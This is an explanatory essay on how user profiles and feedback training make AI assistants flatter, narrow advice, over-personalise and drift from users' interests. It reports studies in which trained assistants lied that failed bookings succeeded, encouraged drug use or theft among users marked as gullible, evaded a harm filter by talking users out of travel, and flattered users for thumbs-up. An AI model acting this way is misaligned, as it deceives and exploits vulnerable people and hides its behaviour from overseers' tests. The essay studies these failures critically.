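A profile presumably brings out a tendency that training has already created. The usual explanation is human feedback, since people are thought to reward answers that agree with them. To test this, Bhattacharjee and colleagues graded over 41,000 examples from three collections of human choices between answers. In HH-RLHF, which Anthropic collected from paid workers, the preferred answer was the more agreeable one in 35.5 per cent of pairs and the less agreeable one in 24.9 per cent, a gap of 10.6 points. The gap was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote between models, and 1.5 points in Community Alignment, which uses annotators in five countries. Ties were the most common result in all three.

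Much of this agreement was appropriate. In the first two collections, the gap was over 14 points when the user had made a valid factual claim. When only inappropriate agreement was counted, the gaps shrank to 2.3, 2.0 and 0.1 points. The preferred answers were also less likely to contradict a user who was right, and efforts to reduce sycophancy could easily make assistants contradict correct users more often.

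The one large exception was in Chatbot Arena, where voters favoured the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points when a user made an invalid claim about a moral or personal matter. Community Alignment's annotators slightly favoured the less agreeable answer in such cases. So people do sometimes reward flattery, on the kind of question Ingrid might ask about a quarrel with her sister. The researchers did not train a model on these choices, so it is unknown how much of this preference a model would learn. Training on one user's own reactions raises further problems, which the next section discusses.

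Developers also use models as graders, with a written rubric that describes a good answer. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked Claude Opus to write rubrics for 20 values, such as supportiveness and empathy, without mentioning agreement. Some of the rubrics rewarded agreement anyway. The one for supportiveness favoured answers that "validate their views", and the one for social harmony favoured avoiding corrections "even when the user is factually wrong".

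They then trained Llama 3.2 3B, a small model, once on each rubric and once on a rubric for the opposite value. After 1,000 training steps, the average rate of inappropriate agreement was 39.9 per cent with the value rubrics, 36.9 per cent with their opposites and 37.9 per cent with a neutral rubric. In all 20 pairs, the value rubric produced more inappropriate agreement than its opposite, and the average gap grew from 0.3 points at step 10 to 2.95. The researchers had picked these values because graders using them tended to favour sycophantic answers, and 20 values chosen at random had effects in both directions. The experiment shows that a kindly worded rubric can teach a model to flatter, but not how often this happens in practice. An operator that tells its model to "support the user's values" would be wise to add that support does not include confirming mistakes.

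### Fewer options than the user could use

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models*, tested 13 models with and without a profile and memories retrieved from past conversations. To measure narrowing, they combined 100 open questions, such as how to earn some extra income, with 50 invented users. They pooled the suggestions from all the answers into one list per question, and a model marked the set *A* of suggestions that would be useful to a particular user. If *C* is the set that the assistant actually offered, the score is the share of useful options it included:

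|*C* ∩ *A*| / |*A*|.

On average, answers included 81.3 per cent of the options that would have suited the user when they were written with no information about that person, but 39.6 per cent when they were written with a profile and memories.

This may be less serious than it sounds, because few people want 20 suggestions. Human raters' average usefulness score fell only from 4.6 to 4.3 out of 5. Which options disappear matters more. On the question about extra income, the models steered users of 22 and under towards online surveys and small digital tasks, steered women towards selling crafts, and dropped consulting for people in poor health. These patterns come from a single question, and with 42 options compared across many attributes, some will be due to chance, but they look a lot like familiar stereotypes. For Ingrid, the risk is that the assistant leaves freelancing off her list because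 it has labelled her "anxious about money", and she would have no way of knowing.

A profile can also make answers to different questions more alike. Hu and colleagues asked several questions about one of a user's interests and converted the answers into vectors, lists of numbers that are close together when the meanings are similar. Their variety score is one minus the average similarity between pairs of answers. For GPT-4o-mini, it fell from 0.72 without memory to between 0.54 and 0.63 with it. For example, if Ingrid asked about dictionaries, evening classes and professional bodies for translators, all three answers might bring up free mornings.

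### Personal details where they do not belong

In tests by Wang and colleagues, Claude Haiku 4.5 correctly explained the difference between two measures of national income, then compared them to crime statistics because the user was a retired police officer. It also explained a balance sheet to a student, then recommended counselling. When a user asked what "liquidity" means in finance, Gemini 2.5 Pro began by offering condolences for the grandparent who had left them money.

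A grading model rated such answers from 1 to 5, and the researchers converted the ratings to a scale where 100 means no needless personal references. The average fell from 99.9 without user information to 54.0 with a profile and memories, though GPT-5.4-mini scored 96.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 15.6. A profile also reduced accuracy on standard tests of knowledge and reasoning by up to 4.3 per cent.

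Human raters found the personalised answers slightly more useful, scoring them 3.6 out of 5 compared with 3.1. The retired policeman may have enjoyed the comparison he was given, but unprompted condolences or advice about anxiety are harder to justify, particularly if the user is sharing a screen with colleagues.

The difficult questions resemble something in the user's profile but aren't about the user. If Ingrid asked how translators in Japan are paid because her nephew had a school project, a search of her stored memories would find plenty about translation, all of it irrelevant. On 100 such questions, Hu and colleagues found that GPT-4o-mini's score for avoiding needless personal references dropped from 99.6 to between 37 and 59, depending on the memory system. A filter that checks only whether a memory is on the same topic as the question would not remove the irrelevant memories.

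Better recall did not reduce over-personalisation. MEMOS, a system that builds structured records of the user, scored highest on a separate recall test, with 78 points out of 100 against 49 for a simple search of old conversations, but it over-personalised more than the simple search. Mem0 also over-personalised more than the simple search, though it scored only 6 for recall, so an operator can't assume that a system with weaker recall will over-personalise less.

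In an experiment by Wang and colleagues, asking the model to decide first whether it needed the profile worked well for stray details, raising Claude Haiku 4.5's score from 15.6 to 91.0. It did much less for the other faults. The model's share of useful options rose only from 30.6 to 38.9 per cent, compared with 83.0 per cent when it knew nothing about the user. So it is much harder to stop a profile influencing the answer than to stop the model mentioning it. This makes ChatGPT's "Don't mention this again" control look more worrying, although nobody has run the same experiment on it.

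### Why the numbers differ so much

Wang and colleagues report average "degradation" of 45.9 per cent for irrelevant details, 41.7 per cent for narrowing and 61.7 per cent for sycophancy. These figures are differences in points between two scores out of 100. The sycophancy score fell from 86.9 to 25.3, a proportional drop of 71 per cent. Hu and colleagues report proportional falls, which range from 26.2 to 61.1 per cent across models and memory systems on their 1,700 test items. GPT-4o-mini's worst result, a fall from 83.1 to 40.5, is 51 per cent by their method and would be 43 points by Wang and colleagues' method.

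The studies also count different things as sycophancy. Three of them tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, so its results show how much depends on the test:

| Study | What the researchers scored | No user information | With a profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bhattacharjee and colleagues | Replies that failed to challenge a claim when they should have | 47.9% | about 50% |
| Jain and colleagues | Advice that found no fault with the user | 30% | about 75% |
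| Wang and colleagues | Balance of an evaluation, out of 100 | 55.1 | 0.9 |

In the test by Wang and colleagues, the profile stated a strong preference on the subject of the question. For example, a user who found German Idealism obscure would ask for an assessment of Hegel, and the grader checked whether the answer favoured the user's view. When the researchers reversed the preference in the profile, 94.8 per cent of answers switched sides. This is convincing evidence that the profile caused the bias, but the set-up makes a large effect likely. By contrast, the Meta researchers supplied only a general description of the user, and the false claim was already in the message that every model received.

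The models' different starting rates also distort the comparison. In the Reddit dilemmas, GPT 4.1 Mini's rate of sycophantic answers started at 73 per cent, so it could rise by at most 27 points. It rose by 16, while Gemini's rose by 45 from a start of 30 per cent. Odds, the chance of a sycophantic answer divided by the chance of a sound one, allow for this ceiling. Gemini's odds rose sevenfold, from 30/70 to 75/25, and GPT 4.1 Mini's rose threefold, from 73/27 to 89/11.

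The choice of model matters too, and newer models are not reliably better. GPT 5.1 showed no significant change in the Reddit dilemmas, but in the Meta study a matching profile affected Gemini 3.1 Pro by about 9 points and the older Gemini 2.5 Pro by only about 2. Developers have since released successors to nearly all the models in these studies. An operator can reuse the methods but will have to test its own model with its own profiles and instructions.

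### Telling fitting advice from flattery

Suppose Ingrid's profile reads "values independence, anxious about money", and she writes: "I spend £2,500 a month and I've got £40,000, so that's two years. I can hand in my notice in January, can't I?"

A flattering assistant might answer, "You've obviously thought hard about this, and freedom matters more to you than to most people. Two years is a generous cushion. Go for it!"

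A better answer would be: "£40,000 lasts 16 months at that rate, not two years, and clients can pay late. You could still leave in January. Since free mornings matter so much to you, you could also ask the college for shorter hours, or find some clients first and leave in the summer. If you do go in January, you could choose a balance now at which you'd start looking for a job, so you don't have to decide in a panic."

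Both answers are friendly and both use the profile. The better one uses it to decide which options to dwell on and to suggest a rule that might spare her some worry. The flattering one treats her love of independence as evidence that the plan will work, but wanting freedom doesn't make £40,000 last any longer. Changing the profile makes the difference easier to see:

| Part of the answer | "Values independence" | "Values security" |
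|---|---|---|
| How long the money lasts | 16 months | 16 months |
| Whether "two years" is right | No | No |
| Serious risks | Late payment, no sick pay | Late payment, no sick pay |
| Main options | Leave now, shorter hours, clients first | Leave now, shorter hours, clients first |
| Option to discuss first | Shorter hours | Clients first |
| Tone and length | As she prefers | As she prefers |

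The first four rows and the assistant's stated certainty should never vary with a psychological profile, though new facts, such as a higher rent, can change them. The last two rows can vary freely. A recommendation can also vary if the assistant gives the reason ("since free mornings matter so much to you"), because Ingrid can then say if the reason is wrong.

One harder case is an example that Bhattacharjee and colleagues used to check their grader, in which a user plans to borrow $50,000 to buy cryptocurrency. The assistant has already objected once, and the user replies that he has done his research and only wants help finding a good rate. The sycophantic reply praises his research and lists lenders. The researchers think the assistant should help with the loan only after examining the plan. That goes too far if the user is an adult who has heard the warning and still wants to proceed,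 since holding back the rates comes close to overruling him. The praise is the sycophantic part, because he has offered no new argument. An assistant could repeat in one sentence that he might lose the money and still owe it, and then give him the rates.

To check for flattery, an operator can send the same question with the user's profile, with no profile, with a stranger's profile and with the opposite of the user's profile. Each version needs several runs because answers vary by chance. The stranger's profile shows whether any profile would have had the same effect. Comparing answers question by question keeps differences in difficulty between questions from hiding the effect.

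Measuring whether a profile makes answers more sycophantic takes more questions than one might expect. Suppose the profile turns a sound answer into a sycophantic one on 11 per cent of questions and does the reverse on 4 per cent, for a net effect of 7 points. With *n* questions, the standard error is √((0.15 − 0.07²)/*n*). With 100 questions, the 95 per cent margin of error is about ±7.5 points, too wide to distinguish the effect from zero. With 500, it is about ±3.3 points.

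An answer given without a profile can also be wrong, so it can't serve as the standard of correctness. GPT 4.1 Mini found no fault with the user in 73 per cent of its answers when it had no information about them. If both of Ingrid's answers accepted "two years", comparing them would not reveal the error, so the operator needs its own answer key for the parts that should stay fixed. Questions of taste or values have no such key, and Bhattacharjee and colleagues say that their grader does not cover them. For those questions, an operator can still reverse the profile and have a person compare the two answers and judge whether the profile gives a good reason for each difference.

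## Learning from the user's reactions: how the goal parts from the user's interests

If a profile in the prompt makes an assistant flatter Ingrid, the operator can delete the profile, but training is harder to undo. When an operator trains its model on users' reactions, such as a thumbs-up, the training adjusts the model's parameters to produce more of whatever earned good reactions, whether or not it was good for those users. If the operator repeats this every few weeks, the assistant can move further from its users' interests each time. This growing gap is called drift.

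### An assistant that changes what people want

Suppose Ingrid asks an assistant several times a week about her plan to resign. In spring she gives a thumbs-up to answers with figures in them. The assistant gradually adds more reassurance, she gets used to it, and by autumn the figures annoy her. If reassurance is easier to supply than good advice, an assistant trained to collect as many thumbs-up as possible over the year has an incentive to cause this change. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) point out in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* that nobody at the operator has to intend it. They add that a system with an incentive to influence people won't necessarily act on it, because its training may be too weak or its data too limited.

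Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, put this into mathematics. At step *t* the assistant takes an action *a*ₜ in a situation *s*ₜ. The person is in a cognitive state θₜ, which covers preferences, beliefs and moods, and rates the action accordingly. An assistant trained on reactions as they come in maximises the sum

*R*(*s*₀, *a*₀; θ₀) + *R*(*s*₁, *a*₁; θ₁) + *R*(*s*₂, *a*₂; θ₂) + …

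Each action also affects the next θ, so the assistant can raise the total either by pleasing the person as they are or by turning them into someone easier to please.

In their example, a system can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob. Bob first rates this at −100, but it turns him into a believer, who rates each later showing at +100. The running total is −100, then 0, then +100, so from the third step onwards the system scores higher by converting him than by leaving him alone. In general, if influence lowers the total by *C* at the start and raises it by *g* at every later step, the system gains overall after more than *C*/*g* of those later steps. Carroll and colleagues prove a version of this for a simplified case with two possible states and an irreversible change between them. In that case, any lasting gain in average reward makes influence worthwhile for the system if it plans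 far enough ahead.

Stopping the system from planning ahead is a partial remedy, because it removes some kinds of influence but encourages others. For example, clickbait gets a click now but reduces trust later, so a system that looks only one step ahead will always choose it, while one that looks further may not.

### Whose preferences should count

Once preferences can change, "what the user wants" no longer has a single answer. Carroll and colleagues imagine Alice, who asks her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food and later asks it to order her some. They compare eight possible objectives and find a serious fault in each. Six of them differ in whose judgement counts:

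| Whose judgement counts | Why it is attractive | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| The person at each moment | They are the one living through it | Rewards making them easier to please |
| The person at the start | Removes the direct reason to change them | Holds them to views they may have good reason to give up |
| The person at the end | Hindsight is usually better informed | Allows any change that they come to accept |
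| The person they would have become without the assistant | Leaves room for natural growth | Gives up improvements the assistant could have brought |
| One version that the designers consider right | Gives a clear target | The designers have to choose it |
| Every possible version, none of which may end up worse off than without the assistant | Rules out most harm | Often permits only doing nothing |

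The other two objectives forbid influence altogether or look only one step ahead.

Judging by a person's starting preferences doesn't prevent an assistant from influencing them. In a case adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man wants above all to be a poet, even if it makes him unhappy. An assistant that serves this wish will push him into a life he then hates.

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, accept that assistants will influence people and try to set limits on how. One limit, reflective endorsement, requires the person's dissatisfaction with the whole history τ, judged by their final preferences θ_T, to stay below a threshold ε. This limit has the same weakness as the test in the third row of the table. An assistant that had taught Ingrid to prefer reassurance would pass, because it would be judged by the preferences she ended up with. Kanwal and Tran also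 want limits on manipulation and on the distortion of beliefs, and their proposal would have to rely mainly on these. They criticise the strictest test, in the last row, as so cautious that it would often recommend inaction. Carroll and colleagues, who proposed that test, concede this, and in Bob's case doing nothing is the only policy that passes.

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) rejects the assumption behind all these options, that an AI system should basically satisfy preferences. A user's approval is a guide to her interests only if it is informed, which includes knowing how her preferences came to change. One could ask whether Ingrid would have agreed in spring to months of growing reassurance if someone had described it to her, and whether she approves in autumn once she has been told. If she approves only while she doesn't know, her approval is weak evidence that the reassurance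 was in her interests. Bob's conversion would probably fail this test and a language course would pass. Alice remains a hard case because nobody deceived her at either time. The assistant should probably remind her once of what she asked for and then order the food.

### How a profile makes targeting pay

To see what a profile adds, suppose an operator trains its assistant to get thumbs-ups. Any user gives an honest reply a thumbs-up with probability 0.6. An exploitative reply, such as enthusiastic praise for a reckless plan, gets one with probability 0.9 from the 2 per cent of users who are susceptible and 0.1 from everyone else.

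| What the assistant does | Calculation | Average reaction |
|---|---|---|
| Is honest with everyone | 0.6 | 0.600 |
| Exploits everyone | 0.02 × 0.9 + 0.98 × 0.1 | 0.116 |
| Exploits only the susceptible 2 per cent | 0.02 × 0.9 + 0.98 × 0.6 | 0.606 |

If the assistant can't tell users apart, honesty gets a much better average reaction than exploitation, because most users dislike being exploited and their reactions outweigh those of the few who respond well to it. With a profile that identifies those few, the assistant gets a better average reaction by exploiting only them. The gain is only 0.006, or 1 per cent, which makes it hard to notice. 98 per cent of users see no change, but among a million users the assistant is now exploiting 20,000.

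This assumes a perfect profile. If the profile gives a probability *q* that a user is susceptible, exploiting that user gives a higher expected reward when 0.9*q* + 0.1(1 − *q*) > 0.6, or *q* > 0.625. To raise *q* from 0.02 to 0.625, the profile needs a sign that is about 82 times as common among susceptible users as among others. Personality scores inferred from ordinary chats are much weaker evidence than that.

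Milder exploitation requires much weaker evidence about the user. If the other users give flattery a thumbs-up half the time, the threshold falls to *q* > 0.25, and a sign 16 times as common among susceptible users as among others is enough. Some users also supply the sign themselves. Ingrid's "Just tell me I'm not mad for thinking about this" probably reveals more about how she will react to praise than any personality score would. Inaccurate profiling therefore partly protects people from blatant exploitation, but protects them less from flattery.

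### The 2024 experiment with simulated users

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) found that this kind of targeting can emerge in training. Their main assistant was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model already trained for safety. Other language models played the users and rated its replies. In each round, the researchers trained the assistant on its best- and worst-rated conversations, then collected new ones.

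At first, harmful behaviour could win good ratings from every simulated user. Within a few rounds, the assistant was encouraging users who wanted to take drugs or steal. It told others that their travel bookings had gone through when the booking tool had returned an error. It did this because users couldn't check their bookings and gave bad ratings when told about an error.

The researchers then made the therapy-style conversations more realistic. Only 2 per cent of users now rewarded harmful encouragement, and the rest rewarded sound advice. Background in each conversation hinted that these susceptible users were gullible or dependent on the chatbot and that the others made their own decisions. The trained assistant encouraged harmful behaviour in the susceptible users and behaved properly with nearly everyone else. This targeting also appeared when the background gave cues other than the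 word "gullible".

As a safeguard, mixing ordinary safety examples into the training data did little, even when they made up three-quarters of it. Having another model remove harmful conversations before training worked better in some settings, but in the booking task it led the assistant to a subtler tactic. Instead of lying about the booking, the assistant began to talk users out of travelling, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. On standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity, the assistant trained with 2 per cent susceptible users did not differ from the original model, presumably because the tests contained nothing to trigger the harmful behaviour.

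Simulation can't show how common such users are, or how clearly real conversations reveal them. The researchers decided that some users would reward harm and wrote a cue into their backgrounds. In the invented example, this is like choosing the 0.9 and supplying an unusually good profile. They found that ordinary training teaches a model to use such a pattern. Williams and colleagues reply that their result matters as long as a small minority of real users react this way. That is reasonable, but real conversations must also contain a cue that identifies those users.

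The experiment is also limited evidence about today's models. The largest model trained, the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 2, also learned harmful behaviour, but it is small by current standards. A stronger model might be better at recognising susceptible people, or its safety training might be harder to undo. The conversations lasted only one or two exchanges. Training on conversations of up to ten exchanges was too unstable to increase the harm noticeably, so the experiment did not test the slow change of preferences that worries Carroll and colleagues.

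### Training on the reactions of real users

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, with training that included a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The updated model flattered users, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive acts. OpenAI first attributed this to too much attention to short-term feedback, in an explanation quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025). In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it gave an early assessment that several changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

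Before the launch, some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but the small group of users who tried it liked it, and OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy. It released the update because of the users' reactions and began withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI also saw memory make the flattery worse in some cases, but had no evidence that it did so in general.

Meta's experiment is more informative because it varied the strength of the reward. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a reward model to predict whether a Meta AI user would react to a reply with a heart, as users did for about one message in a thousand. They trained three versions of the assistant and tested them on real users.

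| Weight on hearts in training | Change in hearts received | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.7% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The helpfulness score comes from a separate reward model trained on expert judgements. Users often give a heart when they are saying goodbye, so the assistant learned to say goodbye, sometimes repeatedly and for no reason. It also became more cheerful and asked about half as many follow-up questions. The number of hearts rose most in role play, relationship support and companionship. The 28 per cent rise amounts to only 28 extra hearts per 100,000 messages, but training for it changed how the assistant talked to everybody.

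Even a weak preference for flattery can have a large effect after training, so it is only partly reassuring that human choices favour undue agreement weakly, as Bhattacharjee and colleagues found. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyses the usual set-up, in which training maximises reward minus a penalty for moving away from the original model. Let β be the weight of the penalty. If people prefer the flattering one of two otherwise equal replies with probability *p*, the standard solution multiplies the odds of flattery by

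(*p* / (1 − *p*))^(1/β).

With *p* = 0.52 and β = 0.05, the odds of flattery rise about fivefold. A model that flattered half the time would then flatter 83 per cent of the time, because of a preference that a survey might not detect.

Real training mixes many rewards, and the amplification doesn't always appear. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined over half a million rated conversations with Anthropic's Claude. Users gave more thumbs-up than average to conversations that risked distorting their beliefs or leaving their moral judgements or personal decisions to the assistant. The researchers then wrote 360 prompts designed to invite such replies and had one of Anthropic's standard reward models choose the best of up to 32 answers to each. Selecting answers this way made these faults neither much more nor much less common. The reward model had been trained for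 honesty and harmlessness as well as helpfulness, which may have offset users' preference for such replies, but it didn't correct the problem.

The reports from OpenAI and Meta show an assistant changing for all its users at once. Unlike the simulation, they don't show one singling out people whose profiles mark them as susceptible.

### A wrong profile, a wrong objective or a business that needs engagement

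If Ingrid's assistant keeps steering her away from freelancing, there are at least three possible reasons, and they need different remedies.

**The profile is mistaken.** For example, the system might record "anxious about money" after the user has one bad night, and favour safe options from then on. Correcting the entry should fix the advice.

**The objective is wrong.** The profile is accurate, but the assistant has learned that people like Ingrid react well when told there is no hurry. A more detailed profile would make this worse, because the assistant could predict more precisely what she likes to hear.

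**The operator earns more when people keep using the assistant.** The operator may therefore keep an objective it knows is flawed, or choose a flawed one in the first place. Han and colleagues chose hearts partly because they correlated with retention. A rise of 10 percentage points in a new user's share of hearts was associated with 8 per cent higher odds of still being active in the second week. They named retention and engagement as possible future training targets. Longer use directly brings in money where advertising pays for the service, as it now does on ChatGPT's cheaper plans.

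These facts show that operators have a motive, but not that they act on it. Li, Jiang and Liu (2026) propose in *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, as a hypothesis to test, that assistants could repeat the feedback loops of social media in a tighter form, because an assistant can rewrite its answer to meet a user's latest objection, while a feed mostly chooses among existing posts. The commercial incentive can also work in the user's favour. People leave a service they have stopped trusting, and YouTube explored longer planning horizons partly to avoid clickbait. OpenAI withdrew its flattering model within days, after the fault had become obvious, but an operator has much less reason to fix a fault that users enjoy and never discover.

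Meta's case shows that a wrong objective can hurt the operator as well as users. Meta trained its assistant to earn heart reactions, and the assistant kept saying goodbye, which doesn't help a company that wants long conversations. Hearts were a poor guide to both the users' interests and the company's.

To tell the causes apart, an operator can correct the profile and see whether the advice changes. If it doesn't, independent judges can compare the replies that training rewards with the replies they would recommend. Conversations alone won't reveal the commercial motive, so somebody also has to check which figures the developer uses to decide whether to release a new model.

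### Whether better feedback would repair the objective

A natural reply is that the problem comes from relying on quick reactions. If operators asked people later, or asked them to reflect, the objective might match their interests again.

The best evidence for this comes from *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025). An immediate rating depends on what the rater expects to happen next, and the assistant can inflate that expectation. Liang and colleagues therefore collected another rating after a language model had simulated the outcome of each piece of advice. They trained one shopping assistant on immediate ratings and another on these hindsight ratings, then tested both on 200 people who had to buy a product with a required feature, such as a certain screen resolution.

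| Result for human participants | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the decision (out of 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning whether the product met the requirement | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Rate of regret, measured by returns | 64% | 23% |

Customers' immediate ratings of the two assistants were almost the same, although one assistant often misled them. This strongly supports delayed feedback where the outcome is easy to check, as it is with a screen's resolution. But the method assumes that the customer's preferences stay the same and only her knowledge improves. If Ingrid decides not to resign, she will never find out what freelancing would have been like, and the assistant may have changed what she wants by the time anyone asks her.

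Real delayed ratings are harder to collect. Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, built a browser extension that asks people to rate a conversation with an assistant, then asks again when they later do something related, such as booking the trip they had discussed. Eight people used it for two weeks and rated 71 of 182 conversations a second time. When their trust changed, it usually fell, often because they had checked the advice elsewhere. The statistical evidence is weak (*p* = 0.045), especially as they rated six qualities. If none of the six had changed and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one significant result would still be about 26 per cent. The study is better evidence that delayed ratings can be collected than of what they would reveal.

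The Claude ratings provide a rough test of when delaying ratings would help. Conversations in which users had sent messages written by the assistant and regretted it got far fewer thumbs-up than average. Conversations in which users had adopted false beliefs and acted on them got more than average, and most of these users still held the beliefs. The contrast is partly due to the method, because Sharma and colleagues used expressions of regret as one of the signs to identify the first group. But it fits the theory that delay helps only if users discover the mistake, since those who never do would give the same high rating a year later.

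More detailed feedback also has limits. *Feedback by Design* (2026) found that users' comments to chatbots are often too vague to act on, and participants said they struggled to explain what was wrong with an answer. Williams and colleagues point out that paid raters have one advantage over users, which is that the model usually knows nothing about them and so can't target their individual weaknesses. But the raters know nothing about Ingrid, so they can't tell whether free mornings are worth the lost salary to her.

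A reflective judgement would combine what Ingrid wanted before with what she thinks afterwards. In spring, the assistant could ask her how she would like it to respond when she is worried, and she might say, "Give me the figures first." In autumn, it could show her that answer with a fair sample of its replies and ask whether she is content with how it has treated her. If she approves both times, the operator has much better evidence than a thumbs-up. If the two answers conflict, the operator shouldn't assume that the later one is right, though she is entitled to change her mind. No one appears to have trained an assistant this way. The method also depends on the sample being fair, so someone other than the assistant should choose it, since the assistant's own conduct is being judged.

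Better ratings can correct a wrong objective only if the operator uses them. They cost more, arrive months later and may rank a less popular model higher. They also come only from people still using the assistant, so the operator would have to contact some of those who stopped using it.

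## Measuring what personalised assistants do to people over time

To measure how personalisation affects people over time, researchers have to randomly assign them either a personalised assistant or the same assistant without personalisation, then follow both groups. Ratings from people who still use an assistant can't establish its effect on them, because nobody knows how they would have felt without it. Several teams have run these randomised experiments, for between five days and four weeks. Participants often changed as they used the assistants, but personalisation usually explained little of the change.

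### Five days of relationship advice

*Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) reports the trial that comes closest to testing a psychological profile. All nine authors work at Google DeepMind, whose parent company sells a personalised assistant. On five consecutive days, 992 paid participants talked to a chatbot for 15 to 20 minutes about their relationships, such as how to set boundaries or plan a difficult conversation.

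The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of three versions of the chatbot. The control version had no information about the user and kept nothing from one conversation to the next. The memory version received a running summary of earlier conversations. The survey version received a description of the user that Gemini 3.1 Pro had written from a long questionnaire on personality, Schwartz's values, politics, recent life events and hobbies. This description is a psychological profile, but it contained only what participants had stated themselves, and the researchers did not ask the chatbot to infer anything further.

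The researchers registered the main outcomes before the trial and corrected those results for the number of tests. The other comparisons are exploratory and uncorrected, so some may look significant by chance.

| Outcome | Status | Change per day in the control group | Difference with personalisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closeness to the chatbot (7-point scale) | Preregistered | +0.15 | None detected |
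| How deep or intimate the conversation felt (7-point scale) | Preregistered | +0.11 | None detected |
| Accepting impossible suggestions from the chatbot | Preregistered | Measured once | None detected |
| Regret about sharing information | Preregistered | Measured once | None detected |
| Willingness to act on the day's advice (7-point scale) | Exploratory | +0.08 | Lower at first, by 0.34 with memory and 0.39 with the survey |
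| Personal details disclosed, counted in the text | Exploratory | +0.16 | Rose by a further 0.10 a day with memory |

Closeness averaged 4.22 in the survey group, 4.18 in the memory group and 4.16 in the control group. The 95 per cent interval for the difference between the survey and control groups runs from about −0.20 to 0.32. In the control group, closeness rose by about 0.6 between the first day and the fifth. The profile may therefore have had a small effect, but it is unlikely to have added as much closeness as a few more days of use.

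Akbulut and colleagues attribute the general rise to repeated exposure. This explanation is less certain than the result about personalisation, because the study had no comparison group that didn't talk to a chatbot. The listed topics also move from the ideals of a healthy relationship to an old hurt and a difficult conversation, which could make the later sessions feel deeper regardless of what the chatbot did.

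People with the memory version disclosed more and more personal details, but did not report more intimate conversations than other participants did. This matters for privacy because Ingrid could also tell an assistant more each week without noticing. The evidence is thin, since the memory group's average over all five days (3.34 details compared with 3.04) just missed significance after correction. The increase may also be innocent, because a chatbot that remembers yesterday's quarrel invites an update on it.

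People don't always write longer messages to assistants with memory. In *From Momentary Emotion Inference to Sustained Emotion Support* (2026), users' opening messages to a companion chatbot with memory got 3.4 per cent shorter each day, or about a third shorter over two weeks, while their ratings of its helpfulness rose slightly. They may have learned that they didn't need to explain as much.

The lower willingness to act on advice is harder to interpret. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that people may be put off by a chatbot that seems to know them before they have got acquainted, but that can't explain the memory group's result on the first day, when the chatbot had nothing to remember. The only difference from the control version that day was its instructions to tailor its answers and avoid generic ones, and the researchers acknowledge in a footnote that this may be the cause. They also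 write that the survey group caught up over time, but by their estimates it had closed only about half of the gap by the fifth day.

One preregistered result favoured the profile. After the trial, people in the survey group were more comfortable asking human experts for advice than people in the control group, who had become less comfortable with it. The researchers suggest that a chatbot working from a questionnaire feels like a machine, while one that remembers earlier conversations feels more like a person and so competes with people. This is a guess, and they departed from their registered analysis for this outcome. In a figure caption, they also suggest that the survey version may increase regret and that memory makes the chatbot less creepy, but neither difference was significant.

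### A shift in values that lasted minutes

Akbulut and colleagues recorded participants' values before the trial but did not test whether those values changed. In *Deflecting the Value Compass*, Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026) measured values three times in a single session. Each time, their 200 American participants read a different real dilemma posted online, wrote advice to the person who had posted it, and then rated how well they fitted a new set of 19 short descriptions of people. Every dilemma set personal interests against obligations to others, such as a better job in another city against a partner who wanted to stay.

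In the second round, 150 participants first discussed the dilemma with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for up to ten minutes, and the other 50 read a fixed text that the same models had helped to write. The models were told to help the participant think, without recommending anything or promoting any value. No model had a profile of the participant, so this was not a test of personalisation.

The main outcome, personal focus, is the average importance of openness to change and self-enhancement minus that of conservation and concern for others. On a six-point scale, it rose by 0.31 to 0.43 points more among people who had the conversations than in the reading group. The effect was 0.37 standard deviations for Gemini, 0.46 for Claude and 0.51 for ChatGPT. Such a shift would move a person from the middle of the group to between the 64th and 70th percentiles.

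Most of the change came from higher ratings for achievement and power, while participants' raw ratings of concern for others hardly fell. By the end of the next task, which took about six minutes and involved no AI, the difference from the reading group was no longer significant, at between −0.06 and 0.08.

The conversations took nearly four minutes longer than the reading, and the extra time to think might explain part of the shift. Participants' opinions of the models did not predict who shifted, so an operator could not have detected the effect by asking users what they thought of the models.

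A shift in someone's values that fades within minutes can still end up in a lasting profile. Suppose Ingrid discusses her resignation with an assistant for ten minutes, and the system infers her values from the end of the chat. It may record an ambition that the conversation brought out, and then favour ambitious options for months. Rahman and colleagues recommend measuring values before a conversation or some time after it. A study that tests inferred values against a questionnaire given straight after the chat has a similar problem, because the same temporary shift could affect both and make them agree.

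Averaging over several conversations would not fully solve this, because all three assistants moved people towards personal focus. If that happens in most conversations about decisions, the shift will remain in the average.

Nobody knows whether daily conversations would make the shift last. Rahman and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which a 30-minute exercise designed to make people care more about others still had a detectable effect four weeks later. Unlike these conversations, that exercise targeted a particular value.

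### Four weeks with a warmer or colder chatbot

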